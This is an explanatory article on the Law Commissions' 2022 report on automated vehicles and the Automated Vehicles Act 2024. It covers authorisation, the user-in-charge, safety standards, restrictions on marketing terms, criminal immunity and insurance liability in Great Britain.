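# The Law Commissions' 2022 report on automated vehicles: its recommendations and the Act it proposed

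## What the report proposed and how its Act was to be organised

Automated vehicles are road vehicles that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey, with nobody controlling them or watching the road. British road traffic law assumes a human driver at almost every point. In 2018 the UK government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, an expert unit that reports to the Secretary of State for Transport, asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (together, the Law Commissions) to review that law. Both are independent statutory bodies that recommend law reforms for governments and parliaments to enact.

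The Law Commissions published their final report, *Automated Vehicles*, on 26 January 2022 with 75 recommendations. The first was for a new Automated Vehicles Act, which would move responsibility for driving from the person in the driving seat to companies that answer to regulators. Parliament passed an Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but most of it has yet to come into force.

### The review

The Law Commissions had never before tried to reform the law ahead of a technology. They thought that early or rigid rules could stifle innovation and that late ones could lead to deaths. They therefore proposed giving regulators and later ministers more discretion than they would have proposed for a mature industry, which is one reason so much of the scheme still depends on regulations.

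The Law Commissions' terms of reference covered five questions: who counts as the driver, how to divide civil and criminal responsibility when a person and a system share control, how automated vehicles fit into public transport and on-demand services, whether interference with such vehicles calls for new offences, and how to protect other road users. The Commissions were not asked to consider whether automation is a good thing.

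The Law Commissions consulted three times. According to the Scottish Law Commission's project page, *Automated vehicles*, they published the consultation papers on 8 November 2018, 16 October 2019 and 18 December 2020. The first covered safety assurance, liability and the adaptation of road rules, and drew 178 responses. The second covered passenger services with no responsible person on board and drew 109 responses. The third set out a whole regulatory framework and drew 117. The team also held more than 350 meetings.

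Some consultation responses changed the scheme. In their second paper, the Law Commissions proposed a national licence for passenger services alone, but many consultees found the lines between passenger, freight and private vehicles too complex to apply. The Law Commissions settled on a single licence for every vehicle that runs without a responsible human inside. In the third paper, they had named the responsible company after the automated driving system, meaning the hardware and software that do the driving. Consultees objected that nobody can separate the system's safety from that of the vehicle around it, so in the final version the Law Commissions made the company responsible for the whole vehicle.

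### Why existing law does not fit

Road law has two halves, one governing how manufacturers design vehicles and the other how drivers behave. The same split exists internationally, where one working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe deals with technical requirements for vehicles and another with road traffic safety. An automated driving system falls under both halves because it is equipment fitted in a vehicle and also determines what the vehicle does on the road. If such a system runs a red light, that is a breach of the traffic rules and possibly also a product defect.

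Neither vehicle approval nor the rules on driving behaviour work well alone for automated vehicles. Officials traditionally assess a vehicle before it goes on the road, but road rules change often. The Highway Code changed 14 times between 2016 and 2019, so a system that obeyed every rule when it was tested may not obey the rules two years later. The rules on behaviour are mostly enforceable against a driver, and an automated vehicle may not have one.

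The Law Commissions therefore divided up the driver's job. They used the term "dynamic driving" for steering, braking, accelerating, signalling, watching the road and responding to events, all of which a machine can take over. Somebody still has to perform the driver's other duties, such as insuring the vehicle, keeping it roadworthy and making sure that children wear seat belts.

### Three legal actors

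The Authorised Self-Driving Entity (ASDE) is the manufacturer or software developer, or a partnership of the two, that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation and is responsible for how it drives. It must show that it was closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety and that it has enough money to deal with regulatory action and organise a recall.

The user-in-charge is the person in the vehicle who is in a position to operate its controls while a self-driving feature that requires such a person is driving. The user-in-charge is not responsible for dynamic driving but must be qualified and fit to drive, because the vehicle may issue a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set period. The user-in-charge keeps a driver's other duties: insuring the vehicle, securing loads, ensuring seat belts are worn, paying tolls, parking legally and reporting accidents.

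Some vehicles need no user-in-charge, and anyone inside is only a passenger. A licensed organisation, the no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator, oversees these vehicles. Its staff respond when a vehicle alerts them to a problem it cannot handle or when it has been in a collision, but they do not watch the road continuously. If somebody at a screen had to monitor the driving, the Law Commissions would class the arrangement as remote driving, which they left outside the scheme. One company can be both the ASDE and the operator.

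A single car may switch between these arrangements. The Law Commissions gave the example of a car with one feature that drives it on motorways with a user-in-charge and another that parks it in certain car parks without one. Self-driving status therefore applies to a feature within its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is designed to work), so a car that can drive itself only on motorways does not count as self-driving elsewhere.

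### Three schemes, or two

Every new type of vehicle must already pass a technical check, called approval, before it can be sold or registered. The Law Commissions proposed keeping this check and adding three schemes.

The first step under the proposed Act is authorisation, which a vehicle needs after approval and before it may drive itself on the road. At this stage the regulator decides whether the vehicle has features that can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them, and whether a suitable company is responsible for it. The Law Commissions expected the Vehicle Certification Agency, which already grants type approval in Great Britain, to run the scheme initially.

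In-use regulation covers whether authorised vehicles continue to drive safely and legally, for the rest of their lives, as software, roads and rules change. For this role the Law Commissions had in mind the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which already handles market surveillance and vehicle recalls. They wanted the Act to give the powers to the Secretary of State, who could allocate them, rather than name either agency.

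The third scheme, operator licensing, assesses whether an organisation can safely run vehicles with nobody in charge on board. It applies only to NUIC vehicles, and the organisation needs its licence before it oversees any journeys. An organisation that is also the ASDE could submit one joint safety case to the authorisation authority. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are acceptably safe.

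*Automated Vehicles* proposes three new regulatory schemes, for authorisation, in-use regulation and operator licensing. The Law Commissions' four-page overview of the report, published the same day, lists only the first two as schemes. It covers operator licensing under the next heading, on legal actors, where it describes the licensed operator and the safety case that it must submit. Three is the better count, because the operator may be a different organisation from the ASDE and must then show for itself that it can run the vehicles safely. Neither count includes the interim passenger permit, an additional permission for services that carry passengers without a driver or user-in-charge.

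### The 75 recommendations

The Law Commissions did not attach a draft bill, so the structure of the proposed Act has to be inferred from their recommendations. The report's three appendices contain acknowledgements, the terms of reference and an analysis of the current law on misleading marketing. In the table, "New Act" marks matters that needed new primary legislation.

| Recommendations | Subject | Legal form |
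|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Act itself | New Act; request to the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments to work together on a uniform scheme |
| 2–5 | The self-driving test and the user's activities | New Act for the test (2) |
| 6–7 | Safety standard | New Act: duty on the Secretary of State to publish a standard |
| 8–17 | Approval and authorisation | New Act for authorisation, beside a new domestic route to technical approval |
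| 18–33 | In-use regulation | New Act for the regulator and its powers |
| 34–38 | Marketing | New Act: two criminal offences |
| 39–49 | The user-in-charge | New Act: a new legal status, with duties and an immunity |
| 50–60 | Operator licensing | New Act |
| 61–64 | Passenger services | New Act: interim permits, with national accessibility standards and a statutory advisory panel |
| 65 | Candour towards regulators | New Act: criminal offences |
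| 66–69 | Interference with vehicles | Amendment of existing offences, plus an aggravated offence |
| 70–75 | Civil liability | Amendment of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (70); new duties to keep and share data (73–75) |

The report relies mainly on the new Act, because new legal actors and schemes need primary legislation. It proposed more limited changes to the 2018 Act, which makes insurers pay victims directly. The Law Commissions wanted authorisation to replace that Act's procedure for listing vehicles, but judged its liability rules "good enough for now" and advised a review once there was practical experience.

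The Law Commissions wanted only minor additions to the law on interference, since most interference was already criminal. Section 55 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 accordingly extends the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle to cover driving equipment and its software. Section 54, which is not yet in force, creates an offence in England and Wales of endangering road users in a way that makes an automated vehicle break a traffic rule and kill or seriously injure someone. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

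The 2024 Act follows a somewhat different order from the report's recommendations. Part 1 brings together authorisation, operator licensing and the powers to regulate vehicles in use. Part 2 covers the user-in-charge and criminal offences, Part 3 police powers and the investigation of incidents, Part 4 marketing, and Part 5 passenger permits. Part 6 adapts existing regimes such as type approval, and Part 7 contains general provisions.

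### One scheme for Great Britain, and what lay outside it

The UK Parliament at Westminster is responsible for most of the law on automated vehicles, including the subject matter of the Road Traffic Act 1988, vehicle approval and the licensing of bus and coach operators. Taxi and private hire licensing is devolved to the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd (the Welsh Parliament), and by convention Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without their consent.

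The division of powers between Westminster and the devolved governments complicated the user-in-charge's immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. Careless driving falls under the 1988 Act and so under Westminster, while motorway speed limits in Scotland are devolved. An immunity confined to Westminster's powers could therefore have protected someone in Scotland from prosecution for careless driving but not for speeding on a motorway. In Wales the difficulty was with certain civil traffic penalties. The Law Commissions did not think the public would understand an immunity with such gaps, and asked the three governments for a uniform scheme.

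The 2024 Act largely follows that advice. The Secretary of State authorises vehicles for the whole of Great Britain, but passenger permits are partly devolved. The Secretary of State grants them in England, the Scottish Ministers in Scotland and the Welsh Ministers in Wales, except for services in bus-type vehicles, for which the Secretary of State grants permits in all three nations.

Northern Ireland was outside the Law Commissions' remit, which covers only England, Wales and Scotland. The Commissions added that Northern Ireland's law is subject to the Protocol on Ireland/Northern Ireland, part of the Brexit settlement, and that it would need a different system of regulation.

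The government also kept three policy areas for itself: data protection and privacy; theft, cybersecurity and hacking; and land use. The Law Commissions addressed the first two only where their scheme required it, for instance on the data insurers need after a collision. They assumed that Britain's road network would stay roughly as it is and that no existing road user would lose access to it. The review concentrated on passenger transport, but most of its recommendations also apply to freight vehicles. Health and safety law and occupiers' liability continue to govern places closed to the public, such as quarries, ports and warehouses.

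### From the report to the 2024 Act

On the day of publication, the transport minister, Trudy Harrison, promised only to consider the recommendations and respond "in due course", according to the Law Commission's news release, *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*. Ministers then set out a legislative and safety framework in a policy paper, *Connected and automated mobility 2025*, and introduced the Automated Vehicles Bill in the House of Lords on 8 November 2023, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024). The Bill received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024.

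According to the explanatory notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, only Part 7 came into force on Royal Assent, leaving the Secretary of State to commence the rest by regulations. The government launched an *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* in 2024, with 2027 as its target. In June 2025 the Department for Transport narrowed the target to the second half of 2027 and brought forward pilots of small taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026.

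Commencement has since gone in pieces:

- **1 January 2026:** section 55, on tampering, and section 56, which extends the law on unsuitable vehicle parts to software, came into force. So did the power to make regulations on marketing terms.
- **15 May 2026:** nearly all of Part 5, on passenger permits, came into force, without its civil sanctions. Digital Policy Alert's notice on Part 5 and section 93 adds section 93, under which ministers can require traffic authorities to supply information about their traffic regulation measures.
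- **7 January 2027:** the marketing regulations are due to take effect, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

Going by the commencement record up to the summer of 2026, the Act's main provisions are still not in force in December. These include the three schemes in Part 1, the user-in-charge's immunity and the powers to investigate incidents. Even once Part 1 is in force, authorisation cannot start until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) ran from 17 June to 9 September. An earlier call for evidence, *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, covered authorisation, operator licensing and insurance, among other subjects. It closed on 5 March 2026, and the government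 had still not published its response when Simmons & Simmons wrote on 28 July.

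## Getting a vehicle authorised as self-driving

Under the Law Commissions' scheme, approval allows a car to be sold in Britain, but only authorisation allows the person in the driving seat to stop watching the road. For example, a car with a motorway lane-keeping feature can be approved under UN Regulation 157, the international standard for Automated Lane Keeping Systems, and sold in Britain. Its driver must still pay full attention if no British authority has authorised the feature as self-driving.

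### Approval

The maker of the lane-keeping car would probably take the international route. It would get the system approved in a country that applies the UN rules, and Britain would have to accept that approval under a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards. Recommendation 8 adds a domestic route for features that no UN regulation covers yet. The Law Commissions thought this route would suit vehicles built for a local service, because their developers could start without waiting for every member country to agree on a standard.

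Examiners on the domestic route could check a vehicle against a detailed specification, as under most UN regulations, or read a full safety case and judge whether the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets existing standards. The Law Commissions left the method open because Britain was still building its own approval system after leaving the EU. On either route, the complete vehicle then needs GB whole vehicle approval. A software firm that fits its system to another company's car can use a procedure already used for buses and lorries, in which one manufacturer gains approval for the unfinished vehicle and another for the finished one.

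The 1958 agreement also prevents member countries such as Britain from demanding further tests or documents on matters that a UN approval has covered, so the authorisation authority can only examine matters the approval did not cover. Many remain, because no international agreement settles which road rules an automated vehicle must follow or who is responsible for its driving, and an approval authority abroad may know little about British traffic law.

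The Law Commissions first suggested that a feature that failed authorisation might still serve as driver assistance. Consultees objected that a feature designed to work without a driver may be unsafe with one, and that some vehicles may have no steering wheel. In the final scheme, refusal means only that the feature is not self-driving. If Britain considers a UN-approved feature unsafe even with a driver, it can seek to resolve the dispute through negotiation and then binding arbitration.

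### The self-driving test

Recommendation 2 sets the test for authorisation. The authority must be satisfied that a feature can drive the vehicle safely and legally even if nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The authority applies the test to each feature in the vehicle the applicant submitted, and states whether the feature needs a user-in-charge.

The Law Commissions wanted a sharp legal line between driver assistance and self-driving, even though automation is a continuum in engineering terms and a very good assistance system can look much like a self-driving one. Their reason was that people either pay attention or they do not. Research on human factors has found that people are bad at monitoring a task they are not actively doing, and once their attention has drifted they can do little about an imminent collision. A system that seldom fails can be especially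 dangerous, because the failures are too rare to keep the person supervising it alert. It would also be unfair to prosecute people for missing a hazard when the law had allowed them to look away.

The car industry usually classifies automation by the levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 3 the human must take over when the system cannot continue. At Level 4 the system can reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. But SAE's definition of that condition includes stopping in the lane of travel, which some Level 3 systems can also do, and even a Level 4 system may fail in rare cases. The Law Commissions therefore left the distinction out of their test.

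The Law Commissions' test requires more of the vehicle than SAE Level 3 does. SAE expects a Level 3 user to notice an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, and pull over. The Law Commissions thought this unrealistic for somebody who had been reading email, since even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard. They also rejected a German rule that drivers must take over in "obvious circumstances" and a French rule that they must make way for emergency vehicles. Someone with a hearing impairment or loud music playing may not hear a siren. Such lists also risked recording what the system could not do and shifting the blame to its user.

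For the lane-keeping car, this means the system must recognise a flooded carriageway as outside its operational design domain and issue a transition demand, rather than rely on the user to notice the water. The Law Commissions did not expect the system to cope with events as unlikely as a plane landing on the motorway. The user would still have to respond to a fire inside the car, because doing so is not part of dynamic driving.

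### Handing back control

The test allows a feature's safety to depend partly on a person answering a transition demand, which Level 4 does not. Some consultees thought a vehicle that relied on a person in this way was not really driving itself, but most accepted the distinction between watching for trouble and responding to an alarm. The demand must use clear signals to more than one sense and give the user enough time to regain awareness of the situation, and there must be sufficient protection against injury or damage if the user does not take over.

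The signals must include something like a vibration as well as lights and sounds. About one person in six has a hearing impairment. This does not prevent them from driving a car, and the Law Commissions did not want automation to exclude them.

There is no agreed length for the warning. UN Regulation 157 sets a minimum of ten seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 310 metres, but a literature review for the Department for Transport found no single accepted takeover time. The Scottish Law Commission's analysis of consultation responses, *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), reports the law firm DAC Beachcroft's argument that nobody could regain awareness in ten seconds without already monitoring the road to some extent. If that is right, a system with a ten-second warning is only driver assistance, even if it is approved as self-driving. The Law Commissions did not set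 a figure. Instead, each applicant would have to justify its warning period in its safety case, and the authority would issue guidance as evidence accumulated.

Consultees also disagreed about what should happen when nobody takes over. A substantial minority wanted to deny self-driving status to any vehicle that could not stop safely outside a live lane. The Law Commissions replied that some motorways use every lane for traffic, so this rule would hold vehicles to a higher standard than human drivers and might delay the technology for too long. As safeguards, they proposed instead that the user would become responsible for the driving when the warning period ended, and that the vehicle would at least make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

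Making the user responsible does not protect the people in the car behind, so their safety depends on how the vehicle stops and how rarely it needs to. The Law Commissions wanted applicants to disclose how often users were likely to miss a demand to take over, and regulators could require more than a stop in lane. Allowing a stop in lane is reasonable on a road without a hard shoulder, but less convincing where the vehicle could stop somewhere safer, which the Law Commissions did not require it to do.

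Recommendation 5 deals with unintended takeovers. A person who knocks the steering wheel while looking elsewhere could switch off the system without meaning to drive. The Law Commissions wanted safeguards against this in both UN and domestic approval, such as checking where the user is looking or requiring a minimum force on the wheel to switch off the system.

### The company and its evidence

The company behind the vehicle, the ASDE, must be of good repute and have appropriate financial standing. The Law Commissions took these requirements from the licensing of bus and lorry operators. Ministers would define both in regulations. Some developers feared that having to hold large reserves would shut out small companies, so the Law Commissions suggested that companies might use insurance instead of cash.

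The applicant also submits a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads. Regulators can set the level of risk that the vehicle must meet while leaving the applicant some choice about how to prove that it does. A senior person must sign the safety case and may be criminally liable if it is misleading. The applicant also submits an equality impact assessment showing how it has considered disabled people and other protected groups, both inside the vehicle and on the road around it.

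Authorisation also requires the vehicle to record its location whenever a self-driving feature switches on or off or the vehicle detects a collision. UN Regulation 157 requires only a date and time. That may be too little after a light collision that the sensors miss, because a witness is unlikely to know the exact second it happened. With a location, investigators have a better chance of establishing whether a person or the self-driving feature was driving.

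The ASDE's duties would continue for the life of the vehicle. It would have to update the software when road rules change, inform users of a feature's limits, report incidents and co-operate with investigators. A company could appeal if it thought the authority had wrongly refused authorisation. The Law Commissions favoured a 12-week deadline over the 14 days allowed for appeals on vehicle approval, because the applicant might need to rebuild a complex technical argument and would itself bear the cost of delay.

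### How safe is safe enough?

The authority needs a safety standard to decide whether a vehicle drives safely. The Law Commissions offered consultees three standards. Of the 89 who answered, 24 chose "safer than the average human driver" and 22 chose "as safe as a competent and careful human driver". Five preferred the standard of a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and the other 38 proposed variations or alternatives.

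The best argument for the average-driver standard is that delaying automated vehicles leads to avoidable deaths. If these vehicles cause even 5 or 10% fewer casualties than human drivers, using them saves lives immediately and may save many more as the technology improves. A higher standard, which developers may be unable to prove they have met, would keep those vehicles off the road while less safe human drivers continued to drive.

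Supporters of the competent and careful standard could reply that the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or disqualified. A fleet only slightly better than average could still cause some crashes as bad as theirs. Society treats such driving by humans as a crime. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. Society could come to accept the same crashes as a consequence of using automated vehicles, and some victims would never have agreed to the risk.

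An overall average can also hide a shift in risk from people in cars to cyclists and pedestrians. The right comparison depends on the service, since buses are much safer than cars and motorways are safer per mile than other roads.

The Law Commissions concluded that how much risk is acceptable was a political question for elected ministers. Recommendation 6 would require the Secretary of State to publish a measurable safety standard that included a comparison with the harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain. Recommendation 7 would require regulators to have regard to that standard, so they could depart from it only for compelling reasons.

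### The problem of proof

Fatal crashes are so rare that no company can establish a vehicle's death rate before it goes on sale. The Law Commissions cited a 2016 calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. To establish at the 95% confidence level that their death rate was 20% below the US average, automated vehicles would have to cover 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would need 176 years. It would take longer in Britain, where road deaths are rarer. The Law Commissions therefore expected the standard to guide judgement before authorisation and to become a real test only once vehicles were in use.

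The Department for Transport's consultation paper of June 2026 cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, on crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers generally.

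Waymo's 56.7 million miles are less than 1% of RAND's figure, but injuries are far more common than deaths, so a large difference in injury rates can be detected over far fewer miles. The results are strong evidence that driverless vehicles can be safer than the average driver. However, they do not establish a death rate, and they come from one company on American roads. They are also weaker evidence of how the vehicles compare with a careful and competent driver, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for such drivers.

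### The 2024 Act and the draft safety principles

The 2024 Act narrows ministers' choice of safety standard. It requires them to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. This rules out the average-driver standard, which was narrowly the most popular option in the Law Commissions' consultation.

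The Act's self-driving test otherwise stays close to Recommendation 2. A vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it with a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally using that feature. The Secretary of State must give "particular regard" to the statement of safety principles when applying the test, and must report each year on how authorised vehicles as a whole perform against those principles.

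In the June 2026 draft, the Department for Transport set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that a higher standard would add to the requirements of a planned UN regulation on automated driving systems. That regulation also compares systems with a competent and careful driver, and the Department expected it to take effect in early 2027 if adopted. It would make a company's safety case and safety management part of type approval, which would then cover much of what the Law Commissions had reserved for authorisation. Because of the ban on repeating UN checks, the British authority could be left with a narrower task, mainly assessing compliance with British road law and the company's fitness.

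Under the draft's ten principles, a vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions and behave predictably. It should improve safety for everyone, without disproportionately increasing risk to any group, and interact safely with vulnerable road users and the emergency services. It should also stay within its design limits and suit the territory where it operates. Comparisons with human drivers under the last principle should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The Law Commissions similarly suggested excluding drunk, drugged, unlicensed and disqualified drivers.

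Two government agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles for pilot schemes. An advantage of assessing behaviour is that an examiner can observe it before a vehicle goes on sale. The Department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such a driver. This is plausible, but only crash data can confirm it. The draft contains no numerical target, partly because the Department does not expect British deployments to yield statistically significant results in the short to medium term. There is still no measurable standard of the kind the Law Commissions wanted, and the annual reports will have to make up for that.

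The draft also leaves out the handover to a user-in-charge, which the Department intends to cover elsewhere in the regulations. It therefore does not specify how long the warning should last or where a vehicle should stop if nobody responds.

Opinion on the standard was divided before the draft appeared. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence thought careful and competent driving was too low a standard for machines, while others feared that a higher one would delay deployment. People in six government-commissioned workshops moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was above average. ITS UK, an association for the transport technology industry, called the draft a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

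The Institute of the Motor Industry was more critical, objecting that the draft sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate driverless vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). The Department would probably answer that the principles concern the vehicle and that other rules can deal with its upkeep. Those rules would then need to address the institute's concern, since a vehicle with a badly aligned sensor may no longer perform as it did when the authority tested it.

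### Protecting the word "self-driving"

Authorisation would achieve little if companies could call any assistance system self-driving. The Law Commissions found existing consumer law too uncertain to prevent this, partly because it focuses on decisions to buy, and a confused driver may have borrowed the car. They therefore proposed two criminal offences.

Recommendation 34 would reserve the terms "self-drive", "self-driving", "drive itself", "driverless" and "automated vehicle" for authorised features. Using them to describe an unauthorised feature would be an offence, and a disclaimer telling drivers to stay alert would be no defence. Van-hire firms could still advertise "self-drive" rentals, since the phrase there does not refer to automation. The offence would not cover off-road machines or trials with professional safety drivers.

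Under Recommendation 35, a business would commit an offence if its marketing, whatever the wording, was likely to make drivers think that they need not monitor an unauthorised system. Even a car insurance advertisement could be an offence if it showed someone ignoring the road in a car with such a system. The Law Commissions avoided the usual test of a "reasonably prudent" consumer because such a consumer would read the manual, and the danger comes from drivers who do not.

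Businesses marketing from abroad would have a defence if they had taken all reasonable precautions to avoid misleading drivers in Britain. A nominated agency, probably the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, could also accept undertakings or seek court orders, which the Law Commissions thought could work better than prosecution.

Part 4 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adopts both offences, but the first had no effect until ministers specified the restricted words, as Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains. Regulations made in July 2026 list eight terms, which Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives as "automated", "autonomous", "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself", "automated driving", "autonomous driving" and "drive autonomously". The list omits "self-drive" but is otherwise broader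 than the Law Commissions' list. The Commissions had declined to protect "automated" on its own because the motor trade applies such words to everything from gearboxes to windscreen wipers.

From 7 January 2027, businesses may use the eight terms to market a vehicle only if it is authorised under the 2024 Act or listed under the 2018 Act. Authorisation will not have begun by then, and ministers had listed no vehicles by June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). Unless ministers list one first, no car on sale in Britain will qualify when the restriction starts. Simmons & Simmons warn that even without the eight terms, marketing may fall under the confusion offence if it implies that the driver can lawfully disengage.

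## Who answers when the vehicle is driving itself

Suppose a car with an authorised self-driving feature engaged runs a red light and injures a cyclist while the user-in-charge is reading email. A human driver could be prosecuted for running the light and sued by the cyclist. Under the Law Commissions' recommendations, the user-in-charge would be immune from that prosecution, an insurer would compensate the cyclist, and the ASDE would answer to a regulator.

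The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* keeps this division, but its relevant parts are not yet in force. If the crash happened in December 2026, the person in the driving seat would still legally be the driver.

### The person in the driving seat

The Law Commissions' Recommendation 44 would protect a user-in-charge from liability for any criminal offence or civil penalty arising from dynamic driving. Prosecuting people whom the law had allowed to look away would be unfair, and DAC Beachcroft pointed out that users who feared prosecution would keep watching anyway, which would remove much of the point of automation. According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis of responses, the Motorcycle Action Group disagreed, arguing that anyone with a duty to oversee operations is the responsible operator. That is a good argument against immunity for people using driver assistance, but a user-in-charge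 has no duty to oversee the driving, only to respond to a transition demand.

French law gives immunity only to drivers who engaged the system in line with its terms of use. The Law Commissions rejected this condition because manufacturers could keep lengthening the terms to deflect blame, and users might have to decide whether rain was moderate or heavy. They wanted features that would not switch on outside their operational design domain. Only users who deliberately interfered with the system would lose their immunity, for instance by blowing a hairdryer on a temperature sensor so that the feature worked in freezing weather. The 2024 Act narrows this exception further by also requiring that the interference caused the feature to run outside its authorised locations or circumstances.

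The immunity does not cover a driver's other duties. After a collision the car has to stop, because stopping is part of dynamic driving, but the user has to exchange details and report the accident. A user absorbed in email might not notice a light collision, but *Harding v Price* (1948) already gives a defence to drivers who can prove they did not know about an accident. The user must also keep the car roadworthy, which includes installing safety-critical software updates. The Law Commissions wanted ministers to have the power to move some of this duty to the ASDE later.

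Dangerous driving was harder to deal with because the offence covers both how people drive and the state of the vehicle they set off in. In *R v Crossman*, a court convicted a driver of causing death by reckless driving after his badly secured load fell off and killed a pedestrian. The Law Commissions wanted to assure users-in-charge that nobody could prosecute them for dangerous driving, so they proposed a separate offence of using a vehicle in an obviously dangerous state. The 2024 Act creates this offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, five if someone is seriously injured and life if someone dies. The user in the example might face this charge if badly stowed luggage plainly covered the car's cameras.

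Users-in-charge must also be fit to drive. The Law Commissions listed seven new offences, such as acting as a user-in-charge while drunk or disqualified, and proposed another for anyone who caused or permitted an unfit person to take the role. Learners could be users-in-charge if they were with an approved instructor in a car with dual controls. The Law Commissions also proposed an offence of being carried with nobody in the driving seat, in case a group of drunk friends all sat in the passenger seats. The 2024 Act instead treats the user-in-charge as the driver for every purpose except the immunity, and someone who leaves the driving seat keeps that status until another person takes over or the feature is disengaged.

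### Sleeping, phones and missed handovers

The Law Commissions also ruled out sleeping and using a handheld phone, since the user must stay able to respond to a transition demand. The Association of British Insurers and the research centre Thatcham Research had suggested that cars monitor users to prevent them from sleeping. Consultees objected to phones because, unlike built-in screens, they would not cut out when the car issued a demand. Transport for London said that drivers already used phones illegally and that automation might increase the temptation.

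The 2024 Act's rules on users-in-charge do not mention using a handheld phone or sleeping. The ban on handheld phones should still apply, because existing law applies to a user-in-charge as it would to a driver who did the same thing. The law on sleeping is less clear. Courts have convicted drivers of dangerous driving for falling asleep, but the user-in-charge is immune from that offence while the self-driving feature is engaged. Ministers could address sleeping through authorisation requirements, or use their power to change how existing traffic laws apply to users-in-charge.

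If the user had ignored a transition demand before the car reached the junction, Recommendation 48 would end the immunity when the warning period ran out. Missing the demand would not itself be an offence, so the user would have committed none if the car then parked safely. But if the car stopped in a motorway lane, the user could be guilty of careless or even dangerous driving.

The 2024 Act protects the user more, because the user keeps the immunity if the offence happened because the car broke its requirement to deal safely with a missed handover. A car that ran a red light after an unanswered demand to take over would probably have broken that requirement. But if regulators had accepted stopping in lane as safe enough, the user would still be liable for the stop.

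The user might instead look up, see the cyclist and grab the wheel too late. The Law Commissions first suggested a defence only if a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence. The Bar Council thought this too strict, and the testing project CertiCAV pointed out that someone who has just looked up may drive worse than someone already paying attention. The final test, which the 2024 Act adopts, is whether the person drove as well as one could reasonably expect of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances.

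Consultees also asked about users who miss a transition demand because of a heart attack or stroke. The law in England and Wales usually excuses such drivers, but the defence available depends, oddly, on the cause. A diabetic who took insulin and then failed to eat can plead automatism, while one who failed to take insulin must plead insanity. The Law Commissions left this to a wider reform in England and Wales. They recommended a specific defence for Scotland, but the Act's rules on users-in-charge do not include it.

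Under the 2024 Act, defendants who claim the immunity must prove that they were users-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that no transition period had run out. To do so, they will usually need data from the car, which may be held by a company with an interest in blaming them.

### The cyclist's claim

After an ordinary crash, an injured cyclist has to show that the driver was negligent. The 2018 Act makes the insurer directly liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The cyclist would not need to prove that anyone was at fault or explain why the software failed. One policy must cover both human and automated driving, so a dispute about which was in control should not leave the cyclist facing two insurers that each deny liability.

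The user-in-charge can also claim for injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. A user who carelessly engaged the self-driving feature could therefore be denied compensation while remaining immune from prosecution.

The Law Commissions called the 2018 Act "good enough for now" despite two weaknesses. The first is how the court must reduce compensation when an injured cyclist was partly to blame. It has to imagine that the claim is against someone other than the insurer, and that the insurer was at fault for the car's behaviour. The second is that the Act leaves the meaning of "caused" uncertain. There is little doubt that an automated car caused a collision if it ran a red light and hit someone. It is less clear whether the automated car caused the collision if it stopped unexpectedly, the car behind it stopped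 too, and a third car hit the second.

Most insurers wanted guidance on causation so that they could price the risk, while many lawyers preferred to leave it to the courts. Of 58 consultees who answered a later question, 38 agreed to wait for practical experience. Stewarts Law, a firm that represents claimants, warned that uncertainty could leave "many victims fighting lengthy and costly legal battles". The Law Commissions replied that nobody could predict what disputes would arise and that courts were used to applying general principles to new facts. This is reasonable for unusual collisions, but their first victims will bear the stress and delay of settling the law. The Law Commissions asked the government to act quickly if that happened.

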